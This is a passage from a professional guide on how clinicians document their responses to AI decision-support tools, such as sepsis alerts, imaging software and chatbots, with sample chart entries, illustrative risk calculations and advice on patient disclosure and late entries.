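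The same is true of the condition on unusual patients, but Mello's teaching case shows why it should be included. A hospital's sepsis software sends no alert for Mr. Park, whose baseline vital signs are unusual because of recent surgery and other illnesses. His nurse notices too late that he is deteriorating, and he dies.

Deciding to do less is also a change of plan. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion that made a finding look benign than one that made it look worse, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for staff who perform ultrasound scans. A physician who cancels a scan because the software found nothing therefore has as much reason to explain her decision as one who orders a scan because it found something.

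### The time it takes

If a physician sees 50 outputs a day and writes about each one for 30 seconds, the writing takes 25 minutes. If she writes about only eight, and spends 45 seconds on each because they need more thought, it takes six minutes. These numbers are illustrative, and the saving depends on how many outputs meet the test.

Eight may be too few. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and the AI differed from their first diagnosis in 499 (38%). They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of those cases and rejected it in the other 104. At that rate, the physician would change her answer or disagree with the AI on 19 of her 50 outputs, and she would spend about 14 minutes a day on entries.

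With some tools, the test would take more time than it saved. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared AI outputs with radiologists' reports for 650 scans and found at least one discrepancy in 84% of them. At that rate, a radiologist reviewing 50 outputs would write about 42 of them. At 45 seconds each, this would take more than half an hour, longer than writing briefly about all 50. Little of that writing would be useful, because a specialist who reviewed the discrepancies agreed with the original report in all but two cases.

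The New Zealand council's limit to disagreements with significant implications for care is therefore essential. It would exclude the 206 scans whose discrepancies involved only minor findings, but that still leaves 340, just over half of all the scans. A department with that many disagreements should adjust the tool or stop using it before asking radiologists to explain twenty or so disagreements a day.

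### What selective recording loses

One court case shows how selective recording can fail. Judge Stahl (1994), in *Lama Romero v. Asociacion*, describes a hospital in Puerto Rico that told its nurses to "chart by exception," recording observations only when a patient's condition changed in an important way. Roberto Romero had a second back operation there on May 15, 1986. Nurses recorded a very bloody bandage two days later, and scattered signs of trouble followed. On the night of May 20 he screamed in pain, and the next day a physician diagnosed an infection between the discs of his spine. A former nurse testified that under the policy she would not have recorded a patient's pain if she gave nothing stronger than an aspirin-type drug.

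The jury awarded Romero and his wife $600,000 against the surgeon and the hospital, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. The court found that jurors could reasonably infer that patchy charting had deprived physicians of the continuous danger signals most likely to make them act early. The case did not involve AI, and the hospital had also broken a regulation that required notes on every shift. But it shows that omissions that look harmless individually can be harmful together. The test above should therefore apply only to the reasons clinicians give for how they respond to AI. They should record symptoms, examination findings and treatment as they always have.

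Selective entries also can't show how often clinicians accept a tool's advice, because they leave out routine acceptances. Only an automatic log can show that. The patients surveyed in *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, a study of AI in prostate cancer diagnosis, would want such a log, since all of them thought the AI output should be recorded and 84.6% wanted the record to include every detail.

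A rule about responding to AI outputs cannot help when the AI produces none. Mr. Park's nurse never received an alert, so the test would not have prompted her to write anything, and her ordinary observations would have been the only warning.

### The parts of an acceptance entry

A full entry for an accepted recommendation has seven parts. Several fit into one sentence, and the software may already store others.

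1. The clinician's own assessment, preferably formed before she saw the output, since committing first gives some protection against the tool's errors. If she saw the output first, she should say so.
2. The output as displayed. "Sepsis Risk High" is accurate, while "AI diagnosed sepsis" turns a risk flag into a diagnosis that the software did not make.
3. The tool and its version.
4. The independent findings that support the output, meaning facts that the software did not use.
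5. The known limits she checked, such as the patients for whom nobody has validated the tool.
6. The action she took.
7. What would change her mind, such as a test result that would make her stop the treatment.

Most of this list also appears in Medical Protection's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 guide from a British organization that supports doctors facing claims and complaints. The guide's acronym, RECORDS, covers the tool's name and version, how, when and why the clinician used it, a comparison with the patient's signs, history and test results, and the clinical rationale. It also covers confirmation that the clinician reviewed all the relevant information, what she discussed with the patient, and any steps she took to prevent foreseeable harm. Putting her own assessment first and saying what would change her mind are additions here.

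The additions make the entry more informative to a colleague. Sivaraman and colleagues' study of critical care fellows distinguishes confirmation, in which the clinician's existing plan matched the AI's, from acceptance, in which the clinician had no plan yet and adopted the AI's. Confirmation was more common. Both would appear in a chart as agreement, but only confirmation involves a second opinion. Stating what would change the plan helps the physician on the next shift know which result to look for, and makes it easier to stop a treatment that began with an alert.

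The clinician can often leave the AI model's version out of the note. In its *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, adopted in 2026, the American College of Radiology expects each practice to keep an inventory of its AI models with their versions, deployment dates and instructions for use. If a hospital does this, anyone can work out the version from the note's date. The instructions are also the best place to find a tool's known limits, and the college wants them to be easily accessible to the tool's users.

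### Why "agree with AI" is not enough

American teaching hospitals dealt with a similar problem long before AI. A resident examines the patient and writes a note, and the supervising physician adds a line. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, rules out "Agree with above" and "Seen and agree" as grounds for payment, even with a signature, in *E/M Service Documentation Provided by Students (Manual Update)* (2018). Such a line does not show whether the supervisor was present, evaluated the patient or had any part in the plan. CMS does accept short notes, such as one in which the supervisor agrees with the resident "except the heart murmur is louder, so I will obtain an echo to evaluate."

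This billing rule is about human colleagues, so it is only an analogy, and it requires little. The agency also accepts a statement that the supervisor saw the patient and agrees with the resident's findings and plan. That statement is enough because the resident's note already contains the reasoning. An AI output may not contain any reasoning, so a clinician who accepts it has to write her own.

To take an invented case, a 74-year-old man is in the hospital with a kidney stone, and the sepsis software flags him. "Agree with AI, antibiotics started" does not show whether anyone examined him. These two sentences do:

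> I suspected an infected kidney stone before opening the flag because the patient had shaking chills, new confusion, and a tender left flank. The "Sepsis Risk High" flag at 4:05 p.m. fits, and no exclusions apply. I sent cultures, started ceftriaxone, and ordered an urgent CT. I will reconsider if the CT shows no blockage and the cultures stay negative.

The entry contains every part except the tool and version, which the hospital can look up. It takes less than 45 seconds to dictate and perhaps a little longer to type.

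An accepted imaging finding can be just as short. Suppose a radiologist reads a chest X-ray as normal, and the software then marks a spot in the left lung. "Agree with AI, 9 mm opacity, CT recommended" gives a finding and a plan, but the finding is simply what the software marked. A better entry would be:

> My first read was normal. The AI (product name, version) then marked a 9 mm opacity in the left lower zone. I can also see it on the lateral view, and it was absent in 2023. It is too far toward the midline to be a nipple shadow, and no vessel runs into it. I recommend CT and will withdraw the finding if the CT is clear.

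The radiologist states that the software changed the reading, so nobody will mistake the result for two independent readings. The remarks about the nipple and the vessel address known causes of false positives. In *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, a consultant radiologist re-examined false positives and found that common causes included shadows from the nipple, breast and shoulder blade, and blood vessels seen end-on.

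Some of this can be left out of the signed report. The American College of Radiology leaves it to each practice to consider whether radiologists should report the AI output and say whether it matches their own reading. It also notes that some states may require them to report the output. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* suggests putting a brief statement in the report, where local policy allows, and the details of any discrepancy in the technical record.

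### Entries that only restate the output

An entry can look thorough and still add nothing to the alert. Suppose the resident had accepted the flag for the woman with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and written this:

> I reviewed the "Sepsis Risk High" flag at 2:22 p.m. Heart rate was 112, and white cells and lactate were raised, consistent with sepsis. Cultures were sent and antibiotics were started.

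The note records a time, an output, three findings and an action. But the three findings are the ones she saw in the flag's summary, so they explain why the software raised the flag and give no further reason to believe it. She could have written the note without seeing the patient, and it does not mention the albuterol and steroids that could account for all three readings.

A simple check is to cross out everything the software already had and see what is left. The kidney stone entry would probably keep the chills, the confusion and the tender flank. All that remains of this one is "considered in clinical context", which could be written about any patient.

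The check is harder to apply when the software reads almost everything. Some tools now process the whole chart, including the notes, and imaging tools analyze the same image as the radiologist. In those cases, the clinician can add information by taking the pulse by hand, asking the patient when the pain began, or comparing the image with an older one that the software did not analyze.

Stock text makes it easy to produce empty entries. A hospital might give its staff a shortcut that inserts "I have reviewed the AI output and its limitations and exercised independent clinical judgment." Medicare's rules for teaching physicians allow automatic text but require the note to include information specific to the patient as well. UBMD, a physicians' group in Buffalo, New York, tells its supervising physicians to add something particular to the patient whenever they use its standard sentence. A hospital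 could do the same for AI by ending the stock sentence with a blank for the finding that persuaded the clinician.

### Recording the use of a chatbot

The clinician's note may be the hospital's only record of a chatbot exchange, and she may not be able to reproduce the exchange later. Koliou and colleagues point out that a language model may answer differently when someone repeats or rewords a question, and that its performance can change between software releases.

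The law firm Clyde & Co's article *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recommends that clinicians who use chatbots document why they chose the tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output to the patient, and why they agreed with it. That is reasonable when the answer affected the patient's care. It would be excessive for a physician who only looked up the usual dose of a familiar drug, and under the four-part test she would normally not need to write anything.

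Suppose the resident had consulted a chatbot about the woman's lactate before deciding what to do. Her entry might be:

> The sepsis flag did not fit my exam, so at 2:30 p.m. I asked a chatbot (name, version) what could raise lactate in a 68-year-old with COPD who is on steroids and frequent albuterol and has no fever. I did not give it my own view. It listed albuterol first and infection second. I agree because I find no source of infection. I will repeat the lactate at 5:40 p.m. and give antibiotics if it rises.

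The words "did not give my own view" are worth including because a model's answer can shift toward a diagnosis mentioned in the prompt. If she had asked whether albuterol was the cause, the note should say that instead. She should also record the runner-up, infection, because "chatbot suggested albuterol" would leave it out.

Summarizing the exchange is usually better than pasting it into the record. A long pasted answer may contain statements that nobody checked, and a later reader could take them for the clinician's own. Medical Protection similarly warns that notes from transcription software should not contain so much unnecessary information that it affects the patient's future care. If the answer relied on a guideline or a study, the clinician should name it and say whether she opened it. NHS Resolution wants organizations' records to include the literature a tool points to.

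Even an approved chatbot may not save the exchange as part of the chart. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, AI tools accumulate prompts, transcripts and alternative recommendations in the background, and health systems must decide which of these belong in the legal medical record. Until her hospital has decided, a clinician should assume that none of them belong there.

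She must also be careful about what she types into the chatbot. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, from British and Irish colorectal surgeons, says that no confidential or identifiable patient data should be entered into an unregulated language model. Her question follows this advice because it includes an age, a disease and some drugs but no name, date of birth or record number.

### Telling the patient

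Guidance differs on when patients should be told about the AI. Medical Protection says broadly that clinicians must share the risks and limits of AI for consent to be valid. The New Zealand council says a simple statement is enough for low-risk AI, but doctors must explicitly inform patients about high-risk AI that influences clinical decisions. The council does not list which tools are high-risk, so a doctor has to judge whether a sepsis flag is high-risk.

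In *JAMA* in 2025, Mello, Char and Xu proposed asking how great the risk of physical harm is and whether the patient has a meaningful opportunity to act on the information, such as by opting out. Mello acknowledges a case for not telling patients, because physicians don't usually disclose other decision support and patients may care more about a physician's judgment than about how she reached it. That argument is persuasive for an alert that only prompted the physician to examine someone, but much weaker when software has estimated the risks of an operation that the patient could refuse. Koliou and colleagues would disclose any such personal estimate, and any AI ranking of treatments, in plain language.

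The man with the infected stone has little to decide about the sepsis flag, and nobody should delay his antibiotics to explain it. His physician can tell him or his family afterward and add a line to the note: "Told patient and daughter that software had flagged possible sepsis and that I had examined him and agreed."

A choice of operation needs a fuller note. Koliou and colleagues recommend recording the estimate, its limits, the alternatives discussed and the reason for the shared decision. For an invented patient about to have part of her bowel removed, the surgeon might write:

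> Told patient that software estimates a leak in about 12 of 100 similar patients within 30 days, and that its developers did not test it in people with Crohn's disease. Discussed operating with and without a temporary stoma; she chose the stoma because she most wants to avoid a second emergency operation.

Some uses of AI require the doctor to get the patient's consent as well as inform them. For the New Zealand council, these include AI that records the consultation, AI that plays a significant role in diagnosis, treatment or the delivery of care, and tools that share identifiable details outside the main medical record or use them for training. In these cases the doctor should explain how declining would affect the patient's care and always record whether the patient consented. For a refusal, "Declined AI reading of scan; explained that report may take a day longer; radiologist to read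 without it" would record both the explanation and the patient's decision.

Local law may require more than professional guidance does. IntuitionLabs' *AI Use Policy for Medical Practices*, a page from a software vendor, reports that Texas has required health practitioners who use AI to disclose it to patients since September 1, 2025. A hospital can meet much of a general duty like this with a standard leaflet that explains what each tool does, how clinicians check it and what choices patients have. The clinician then only has to record that the patient received the leaflet and anything she told the patient about their own result.

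## How to document rejecting or changing a recommendation

A clinician who rejects or changes a recommendation may be wrong, so she should give a reason that colleagues can check and arrange for somebody to find out soon if she was. Radiologists whose reports differed from the lung nodule software were nearly always right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, however, clinicians who rejected the AI's answer were right in only 33 of 104 cases (31.7%), while those who switched to it were right in 379 of 395 (95.9%). Even the otology professors were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections. The clinicians in that study were judging stored images, so those who can examine the patient may do better.

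### The five steps of the entry

1. Confirm that the output belongs to this patient and rests on correct, current data.
2. State what the software recommended.
3. Give the reason against it for this patient.
4. Record what was done instead.
5. Set a time or a finding that will reopen the question.

The clinician should check the data first because a faulty output is a different problem from a disagreement. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, a 2026 design for hospital AI systems, treats a result attached to the wrong patient as a technical failure that the hospital should correct and handle as an incident. A clinician who sees the intended result and reasonably does something else is exercising judgment. If the resident finds that the raised lactate came from another patient's blood sample, she should report the mix-up as well as dismiss the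 flag, because the other patient may otherwise go untreated.

Sometimes the only way to check a reading is to repeat it. *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* advises nurses to find out whether an abnormal value from a wearable sensor reflects poor contact, movement or a broken device, then repeat the vital signs and review when the child last had drugs such as steroids or fever reducers. The same review would help in the sepsis case, because steroids can suppress a fever, which makes the woman's normal temperature weaker evidence against infection than it would be in most patients.

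The entry should also state which part of the advice the clinician rejected. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, recalls an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure whom the hospital's software flagged for sepsis. The hospital's protocol then called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and refused to give them, because her kidneys might not clear the fluid, which could end up in her lungs. He objected to the fluids, and she may well have had sepsis, so an accurate entry would have said "fluids withheld" rather than "sepsis alert overridden," which would have misled the next nurse.

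Recording what the clinician did instead shows that they addressed the problem. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, a South African article written from an insurance perspective, advises doctors to record both their reasons for disagreeing and the steps they took afterward. A note with only "no antibiotics" could describe a patient the resident is watching closely or one she has stopped thinking about.

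A plan to reassess needs a date or a trigger. "Will repeat the blood pressure measurement," the usual override reason in the study by Samal and colleagues, omits when the physician would repeat it and what they would do with the result. "Repeat on June 12 and start lisinopril if still above target" would let a colleague carry out the plan if the physician were away.

### Seven kinds of reason

David Bates, a professor of medicine at Harvard, advises emergency physicians to document "why you are not following a recommendation in that specific patient." He and Dean Sittig, a professor of biomedical informatics in Houston, give several examples in *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?* (Kusterbeck, 2023). The table adapts some of these and adds others.

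| Kind of reason | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| A fact the tool lacked | "Pregnancy test not ordered because she had a hysterectomy in 2019." |
| A wrong input | "The interaction alert is based on warfarin, which he stopped in March. Medication list corrected." |
| A patient outside the tested population | "She is 31 weeks pregnant, and nobody has validated this sepsis software in maternity patients. Assessed on the obstetric pathway." |
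| Contrary findings | "AI marked a collapsed lung, but the line continues beyond the chest wall, so it is a skin fold." |
| A known weakness of the tool | "The alert ignores how a drug is given. This one is a cream, and very little reaches the blood." |
| The patient's preference | "Software recommended insulin. She understands the risks of waiting and wants to try tablets first. Repeat blood test in three months." |
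| An equally acceptable option | "Software suggested lisinopril. The guideline also lists amlodipine as a first choice, and it needs no follow-up blood test." |

The categories overlap, and a clinician can give two reasons if both mattered. For images, *MultiRetNet*, a 2026 paper on software that grades diabetic eye disease, suggests three more specific reasons: poor image quality, a highlighted area in the wrong place, and a finding that makes no anatomical sense. Poor image quality is a wrong input, and the other two are usually contrary findings.

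A benign explanation for an abnormal result is weaker evidence against a diagnosis than a finding that contradicts it, though clinicians often write the two in the same way. Albuterol could explain the woman's raised lactate, so the lactate is poor evidence of sepsis. But a patient who takes albuterol can also have pneumonia. The resident also needs evidence against infection, and she gets some by examining the woman and finding no source.

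Some deviations have little to do with whether the recommendation was right. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts overrides into five types. Two, missing context and genuine clinical disagreement, fit the table well. The others arise when the clinician lacks time, when a local protocol takes precedence, or when the clinician doesn't have the skill or confidence to carry out the advice. In one example, a nurse practitioner agrees that a patient with heart failure should have a recommended drug, but he has never started anyone on it, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist.

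He should say so in the record: "Agree with the drug; referring to cardiology to start it because I have not prescribed it before." If he writes "not appropriate," the cardiologist may look for a medical objection that doesn't exist. Singh and colleagues also warn that a system that learns from overrides could stop recommending a good treatment because many clinicians were unsure how to give it. Their classification came from work on a live system, but they have not yet published tests of its predictions. An honest reason helps the cardiologist whether or not those predictions hold.

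### "Clinical judgment" and "not relevant"

A clinician could have entered "not relevant" for most of the rows in the table, but her colleagues would then not know what to do next. If the patient has had a hysterectomy, nobody needs to act. If the medication list is wrong, someone has to correct it or the alert will return. If the alert does not account for creams, the software's maintainers may be able to fix it. If the patient is pregnant, the next physician should be just as wary of the next flag.

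"Clinical judgment" has a similar problem. It shows only that a clinician made a decision, which is already clear from her signature. Sittig thinks the record should show that she saw the recommendation, thought about it and decided what to do. If she is wrong, her mistake then looks like an error of judgment rather than carelessness. The phrase alone doesn't show that she thought about the recommendation, because someone who dismissed the alert unread could have typed it too.

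A useful reason for an override can be as short as one word, such as "hysterectomy". Sittig puts the override rate for most decision support at over 90%, and clinicians don't have time to write a paragraph about each override.

Hunches are harder to document. Berz argues that "mere unease" doesn't justify declining to use a tool that a national body has endorsed, and that criticism of the tool needs evidence, such as a known bias or a mismatch with the clinician's patients. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, are more sympathetic to trained gut feeling, which they regard as valuable knowledge that is hard to quantify. Several nurses told Scientific American that they had recognized a patient's decline by signs that did not appear on the monitor.

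A clinician can often satisfy both sides by describing what caused the hunch. A colleague can check a note such as "Skin cool and mottled, slower to answer than this morning." If she can't identify the cause, she can write "I am uneasy about him and can't say why; will re-examine at 4 p.m." Unexplained unease is a good reason to look again, and perhaps to do more, but a poor reason to withhold a treatment that the evidence supports.

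### Preferences and equally acceptable options

Under the state medical boards' test, the reason for disagreeing with an AI recommendation should generally be that following it would not uphold the standard of care. The last two reasons in the table fit this test poorly, because insulin and lisinopril would both have been good care.

A patient's refusal still passes the test. Good care requires consent, so giving insulin to a competent adult who has declined it would be substandard even if the recommendation was sound. The refusal has to be informed, which is why the sample sentence mentions that the patient understands the risks. The American College of Physicians similarly wants AI to support independent judgment and recommendations based on the patient's individual needs and values, according to RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026). A patient's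 wish has less force when she asks for something harmful, because wanting a bad treatment does not make it acceptable.

An equally acceptable option fails the test as worded, so the clinician has to rely on the boards' broader expectation that she can explain why her choice meets the standard. This is easier under English law, where two different treatments can both satisfy the legal tests. Berz explains that under *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, and under *Bolitho* that opinion must also be logically defensible.

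If the boards applied the narrow wording strictly, physicians would have an incentive to exaggerate, for instance by describing lisinopril as unsafe when they merely preferred amlodipine. A false objection could stay in the patient's record for years and could keep him from getting a drug he needs later. The note should state that the recommended option was acceptable, name the support for the alternative, and give the small reason the physician chose it.

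### An illustrative example: how much risk remains

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of the patients on a ward have sepsis. The software flags 80% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients, 20 have sepsis and 980 do not.

- True alerts: 80% of 20 = 16
- False alerts: 10% of 980 = 98
- Positive predictive value: 16 ÷ (16 + 98) = 14.0%

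The resident then examines a flagged patient and finds no source of infection. Suppose this finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, meaning it is one-fifth as common in patients with sepsis as in those without. She combines it with the alert by converting the probability to odds, multiplying by 0.2, and converting back.

- Odds of sepsis after the alert: 16 ÷ 98 = 0.163
- Odds after the examination: 0.163 × 0.2 = 0.0327
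- Probability after the examination: 0.0327 ÷ 1.0327 = 3.2%

About one in 32 such patients has sepsis. Immediate antibiotics are therefore questionable in a stable patient, since 31 of the 32 would take them unnecessarily. But her risk is still higher than the 2% it was before the alert, because the alert multiplied her odds of sepsis by eight (80% ÷ 10%) and the examination divided them by only five. She is also about seven times as likely to have sepsis as a patient whom the software did not flag (4 of 886, or 0.45%).

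A recheck suits this level of risk. It requires a blood sample and a few minutes, and it gives the resident a chance to catch the one patient in 32 before she becomes much sicker. If the patient were already in shock, waiting three hours could be fatal, so the same 3.2% risk might justify treating at once.

The resident's note could read:

> The "Sepsis Risk High" flag appeared at 2:10 p.m. I confirmed the patient's identity, heart rate and lactate. I think sepsis is unlikely because I find no source of infection on full exam, and albuterol and steroids could explain the readings. The patient has no fever, but steroids could mask one, and some risk remains. I am holding antibiotics. We have sent cultures and will check vital signs hourly and repeat the lactate at 5:40 p.m. Dr. (name) will check the result. Staff should call at once for confusion, falling blood pressure or faster breathing.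 We will start antibiotics if any of these occur or the lactate rises.

The note leaves out the 3.2% because the figure would look more exact than it is. The note also names who will check the lactate because the resident may have gone home by then.

The arithmetic assumes that the examination is independent of the alert. If the software has already used the patient's temperature, the clinician can't count "no fever" as new evidence. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are related, the accuracy of the second depends on the result of the first. A likelihood ratio measured in all patients may therefore be wrong for those the software has flagged.

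The starting figure matters just as much. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model and found a positive predictive value of 14.5% per hospitalization, very close to the example. When the researchers counted each prediction separately, this value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. With a starting risk of 4%, the same examination would leave a risk of about 0.8%. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that performance varied widely across four American health systems and recommends that each institution validate the model locally. A physician can do this calculation only if her hospital gives her its own figures.

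### Accepting part of a recommendation

Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, a history of bleeding from the gut, and chronic kidney disease. The software recommends full-dose anticoagulation (drugs that prevent clotting). The physician, Dr. Parker, would rather withhold them and monitor the patient closely. Guidelines allow either option. After reconsidering, she chooses a short course of anticoagulation, which has a lower risk of bleeding than the full treatment.

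An entry for a partial acceptance should separate what the clinician accepted from what she changed:

> The software recommended full-dose anticoagulation. I agree that the scan shows a small clot. I had planned only to monitor, but now think the clot needs treatment. I am giving a short course because of previous gut bleeding and kidney disease. The patient is worried about bleeding and agrees. Review is planned for Thursday, or sooner for bleeding or worse breathlessness.

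The remark about her original plan shows that the software influenced her. Without that remark, a reader would know only that she gave less treatment than the software advised, not that she gave more than she had originally planned.

A compromise with the AI's recommendation needs its own clinical reason. Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians often improved on poor sepsis advice by choosing a plan close to the one recommended. But half a course of antibiotics could be worse than either a full course or none. Dr. Parker's compromise is defensible because a short course is a recognized treatment and the patient's bleeding risk is a reason to prefer it.

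Pozzi and colleagues oppose using a standard protocol to resolve all disagreements with AI. The clinician's judgment and the software's recommendation may be based on different evidence, different weightings of the same evidence, or different value priorities, and both may be partly right or both wrong. The five steps are compatible with this view because they standardize what the clinician records and leave the decision to her.

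### Acting when the tool flagged nothing

A clinician who treats a patient for sepsis when the AI has not flagged it has no displayed recommendation to reject. But colleagues may take the missing flag as reassurance and question or stop the treatment. She should mention the missing flag when that seems likely, or when others had delayed care because of it.

The absence of a flag makes sepsis less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a physician thinks a patient has a 20% chance of sepsis. With the software in the illustrative example, a missing flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.22 (20% ÷ 90%) and would lower that chance to about 5%. *Accuracy of AI-assisted diagnostic tools for Schistosoma haematobium*, a review of AI tests for a parasitic worm, gives a similar example in which a negative test lowers a 20% chance of infection to about 3%. Because sepsis can kill within hours, a 5% chance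 is still good reason to investigate.

Mr. Park, the patient in Mello's teaching case whose unusual baseline kept the software silent, could have benefited from an entry like this invented one:

> No sepsis flag. BP of 112/64 is in the normal range, but his usual systolic is about 160, and he is newly drowsy. Treating as possible sepsis with cultures, lactate and antibiotics now. The lack of a flag is not a reason to stop treatment. Review at 6 p.m. with results.

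The clinician should also check that the software was working, because the absence of a flag is evidence about the patient only if it was. The design in *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* would display a message when an assessment is unavailable and would never substitute a low-risk score. Not every system does this, so a blank screen could mean either that the software raised no flag or that it was down.

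### When a nurse and a physician disagree

Nurses often carry out the steps that an alert triggers, but they may not have the authority to stop them. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in California who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not take her patient's leukemia into account. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override. At the hospital in Shenzhen, China, described in *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward*, nurses may reject suggested tasks, such as a reminder to turn a patient, but they must consult a physician before overriding advice on diagnosis or treatment.

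Such rules help prevent nurses from wrongly withholding treatment, but they also mean that a nurse with a good objection needs a quick way to reach someone who can act on it. AHRQ's *Tool* describes the Two-Challenge Rule, which came from aviation and is best reserved for situations with a high risk of harm. A team member whose concern is ignored voices it at least twice, then goes to a supervisor and, if necessary, further up the chain of command. The person challenged must acknowledge the concern.

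The Society of Hospital Medicine (2025) recommends two scripts for raising a concern. In CUS, the speaker escalates from "I am concerned" to "I am uncomfortable" to "this might be a safety issue." In ARCC, the speaker asks a question, requests a change, states a concern, and then uses the chain of command. For Hart, the request might have been "Can we ask the doctor about a drug for her blood pressure instead of fluids?"

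In his case, a physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The account is Hart's, and the hospital would not comment on it, so nobody can be certain that the fluids would have harmed her. But Hart had a specific, checkable reason, and the patient needed a decision within minutes. A nurse in a similar position could write:

> Sepsis protocol calls for IV fluids. Held at 7:08 p.m. because patient has a dialysis catheter and I am concerned about fluid in her lungs. BP 78/40. Raised concern with charge nurse twice. Dr. (name) called at 7:10, at bedside 7:12, and ordered dopamine instead. Started 7:16; BP every 5 minutes.

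The entry contains facts and times, not accusations. If the physician had heard the objection and ordered the fluids anyway, the nurse would record that, and the physician should write why the benefit outweighed the risk to the patient's lungs. Neither should edit the other's entry to make the two agree. Complaints about staffing or a colleague's attitude belong in an incident report.

### Second opinions and conversations with the patient

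When an AI system contradicts a physician about something serious, the first question is usually whether another test could settle the disagreement. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* surveyed cardiologists about such conflicts over coronary artery disease. They most often said they would order more investigations. Others would consult a colleague or review the patient's wider data, and a few would do nothing further.

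Kempt and Nagel would require a second physician for every conflicting diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues object that this can delay urgent treatment, such as for a clot in the lung, and that the second physician may propose a third option. Berz suggests an approach that is more selective and more practical, in which cases in high-stakes fields such as oncology and emergency care are automatically sent to human review, particularly when the software reports low confidence or high risk. A second opinion is most worthwhile when a mistake would be grave, a test can't settle the matter quickly, and the patient can safely wait. If the patient can't wait, the physician may have to treat the more dangerous possibility before the colleague arrives.

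The second physician should look at the patient or the scan before hearing either view, to avoid anchoring. The note should record whether that happened:

> The AI marked a possible bleed on the head CT; I read the scan as normal. Dr. (name) reviewed it at 3:20 p.m. without seeing either reading and also found no bleed. I am holding blood thinners until a repeat scan at 9 p.m. because a missed bleed would be dangerous.

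A conversation with the patient helps most when the disagreement is about values. In the case of the lung clot, the software's recommendation and Dr. Parker's are both cautious, but the software's is meant to prevent another clot and hers is meant to prevent bleeding. The patient can say which of those outcomes he fears more, but not whether the software or Dr. Parker read the scan correctly. Berz warns against asking patients to decide between rival authorities when they can't assess either one.

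The physician should explain the options and make her own recommendation, rather than ask the patient to resolve her disagreement with the software. A suitable entry would be "Explained that software favors full treatment to prevent clots and that I favor a short course because of bleeding risk. He fears another bleed more than another clot and chose the short course."

### Timing and late entries

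The best time to write the reason is before the result that will test it comes back. If the resident is too busy to write the full note before the 5:40 lactate, she can enter one line, such as "Flag seen, no source on exam, holding antibiotics, lactate 5:40," and expand on it later.

A clinician can legitimately add to the record later if she labels the addition honestly. UTHealth Houston's *Late Entry, Addendum, Amendment, or Attestation?* distinguishes three kinds of additions. The examples of them here are invented.

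| Addition | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Late entry | The clinician knew or did something at the time but left it out | "Late entry, May 4, 8:15 a.m., for May 3, 2:30 p.m.: I examined her chest, abdomen and skin before deciding to hold antibiotics." |
| Addendum | New information has arrived | "Addendum, May 3, 5:55 p.m., to 2:45 note: repeat lactate is lower. Still holding antibiotics; next check at 10 p.m." |
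| Amendment | The original contains an error | "Correction, May 3, 4:00 p.m.: the flag appeared at 2:10, not 1:10. I misread the screen." |

UTHealth Houston permits a late entry only if the clinician fully remembers the event, and it prohibits backdating. In *Tips for Amending Electronic Health Records* (Cascella), the malpractice insurer MedPro advises organizations to require the date and time of any revision, who made it, what changed and why. The original text must remain easy to find.

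CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024) likewise expects clinicians to document services when they provide them and to mark later changes clearly and permanently. These are rules for reviewing Medicare claims, and CMS tells its reviewers not to deny payment merely because a late entry is poorly marked. CGS Medicare (2025), a claims contractor, is stricter about late entries and says clinicians should not add them after it has asked for the records.

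An addition written after a bad outcome may not show what the clinician thought at the time. Once the resident knows that the patient had sepsis, she can't easily separate what she thought at 2:30 from what she now wishes she had thought. UTHealth Houston therefore prohibits amendments that revise clinical judgment after the outcome is known. If she rewrote her reason, the hospital would also lose its best evidence of why she rejected a correct flag, which it needs to prevent the same mistake.

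Altering a note can harm colleagues too. Curi, a malpractice insurer, describes a patient who visited an emergency department four times before doctors found an abscess. The first physician's note listed a possible abscess, so the physicians at the later visits seemed to have ignored a warning. The audit trail showed that the first physician had added that entry after the fourth visit without marking it as late.

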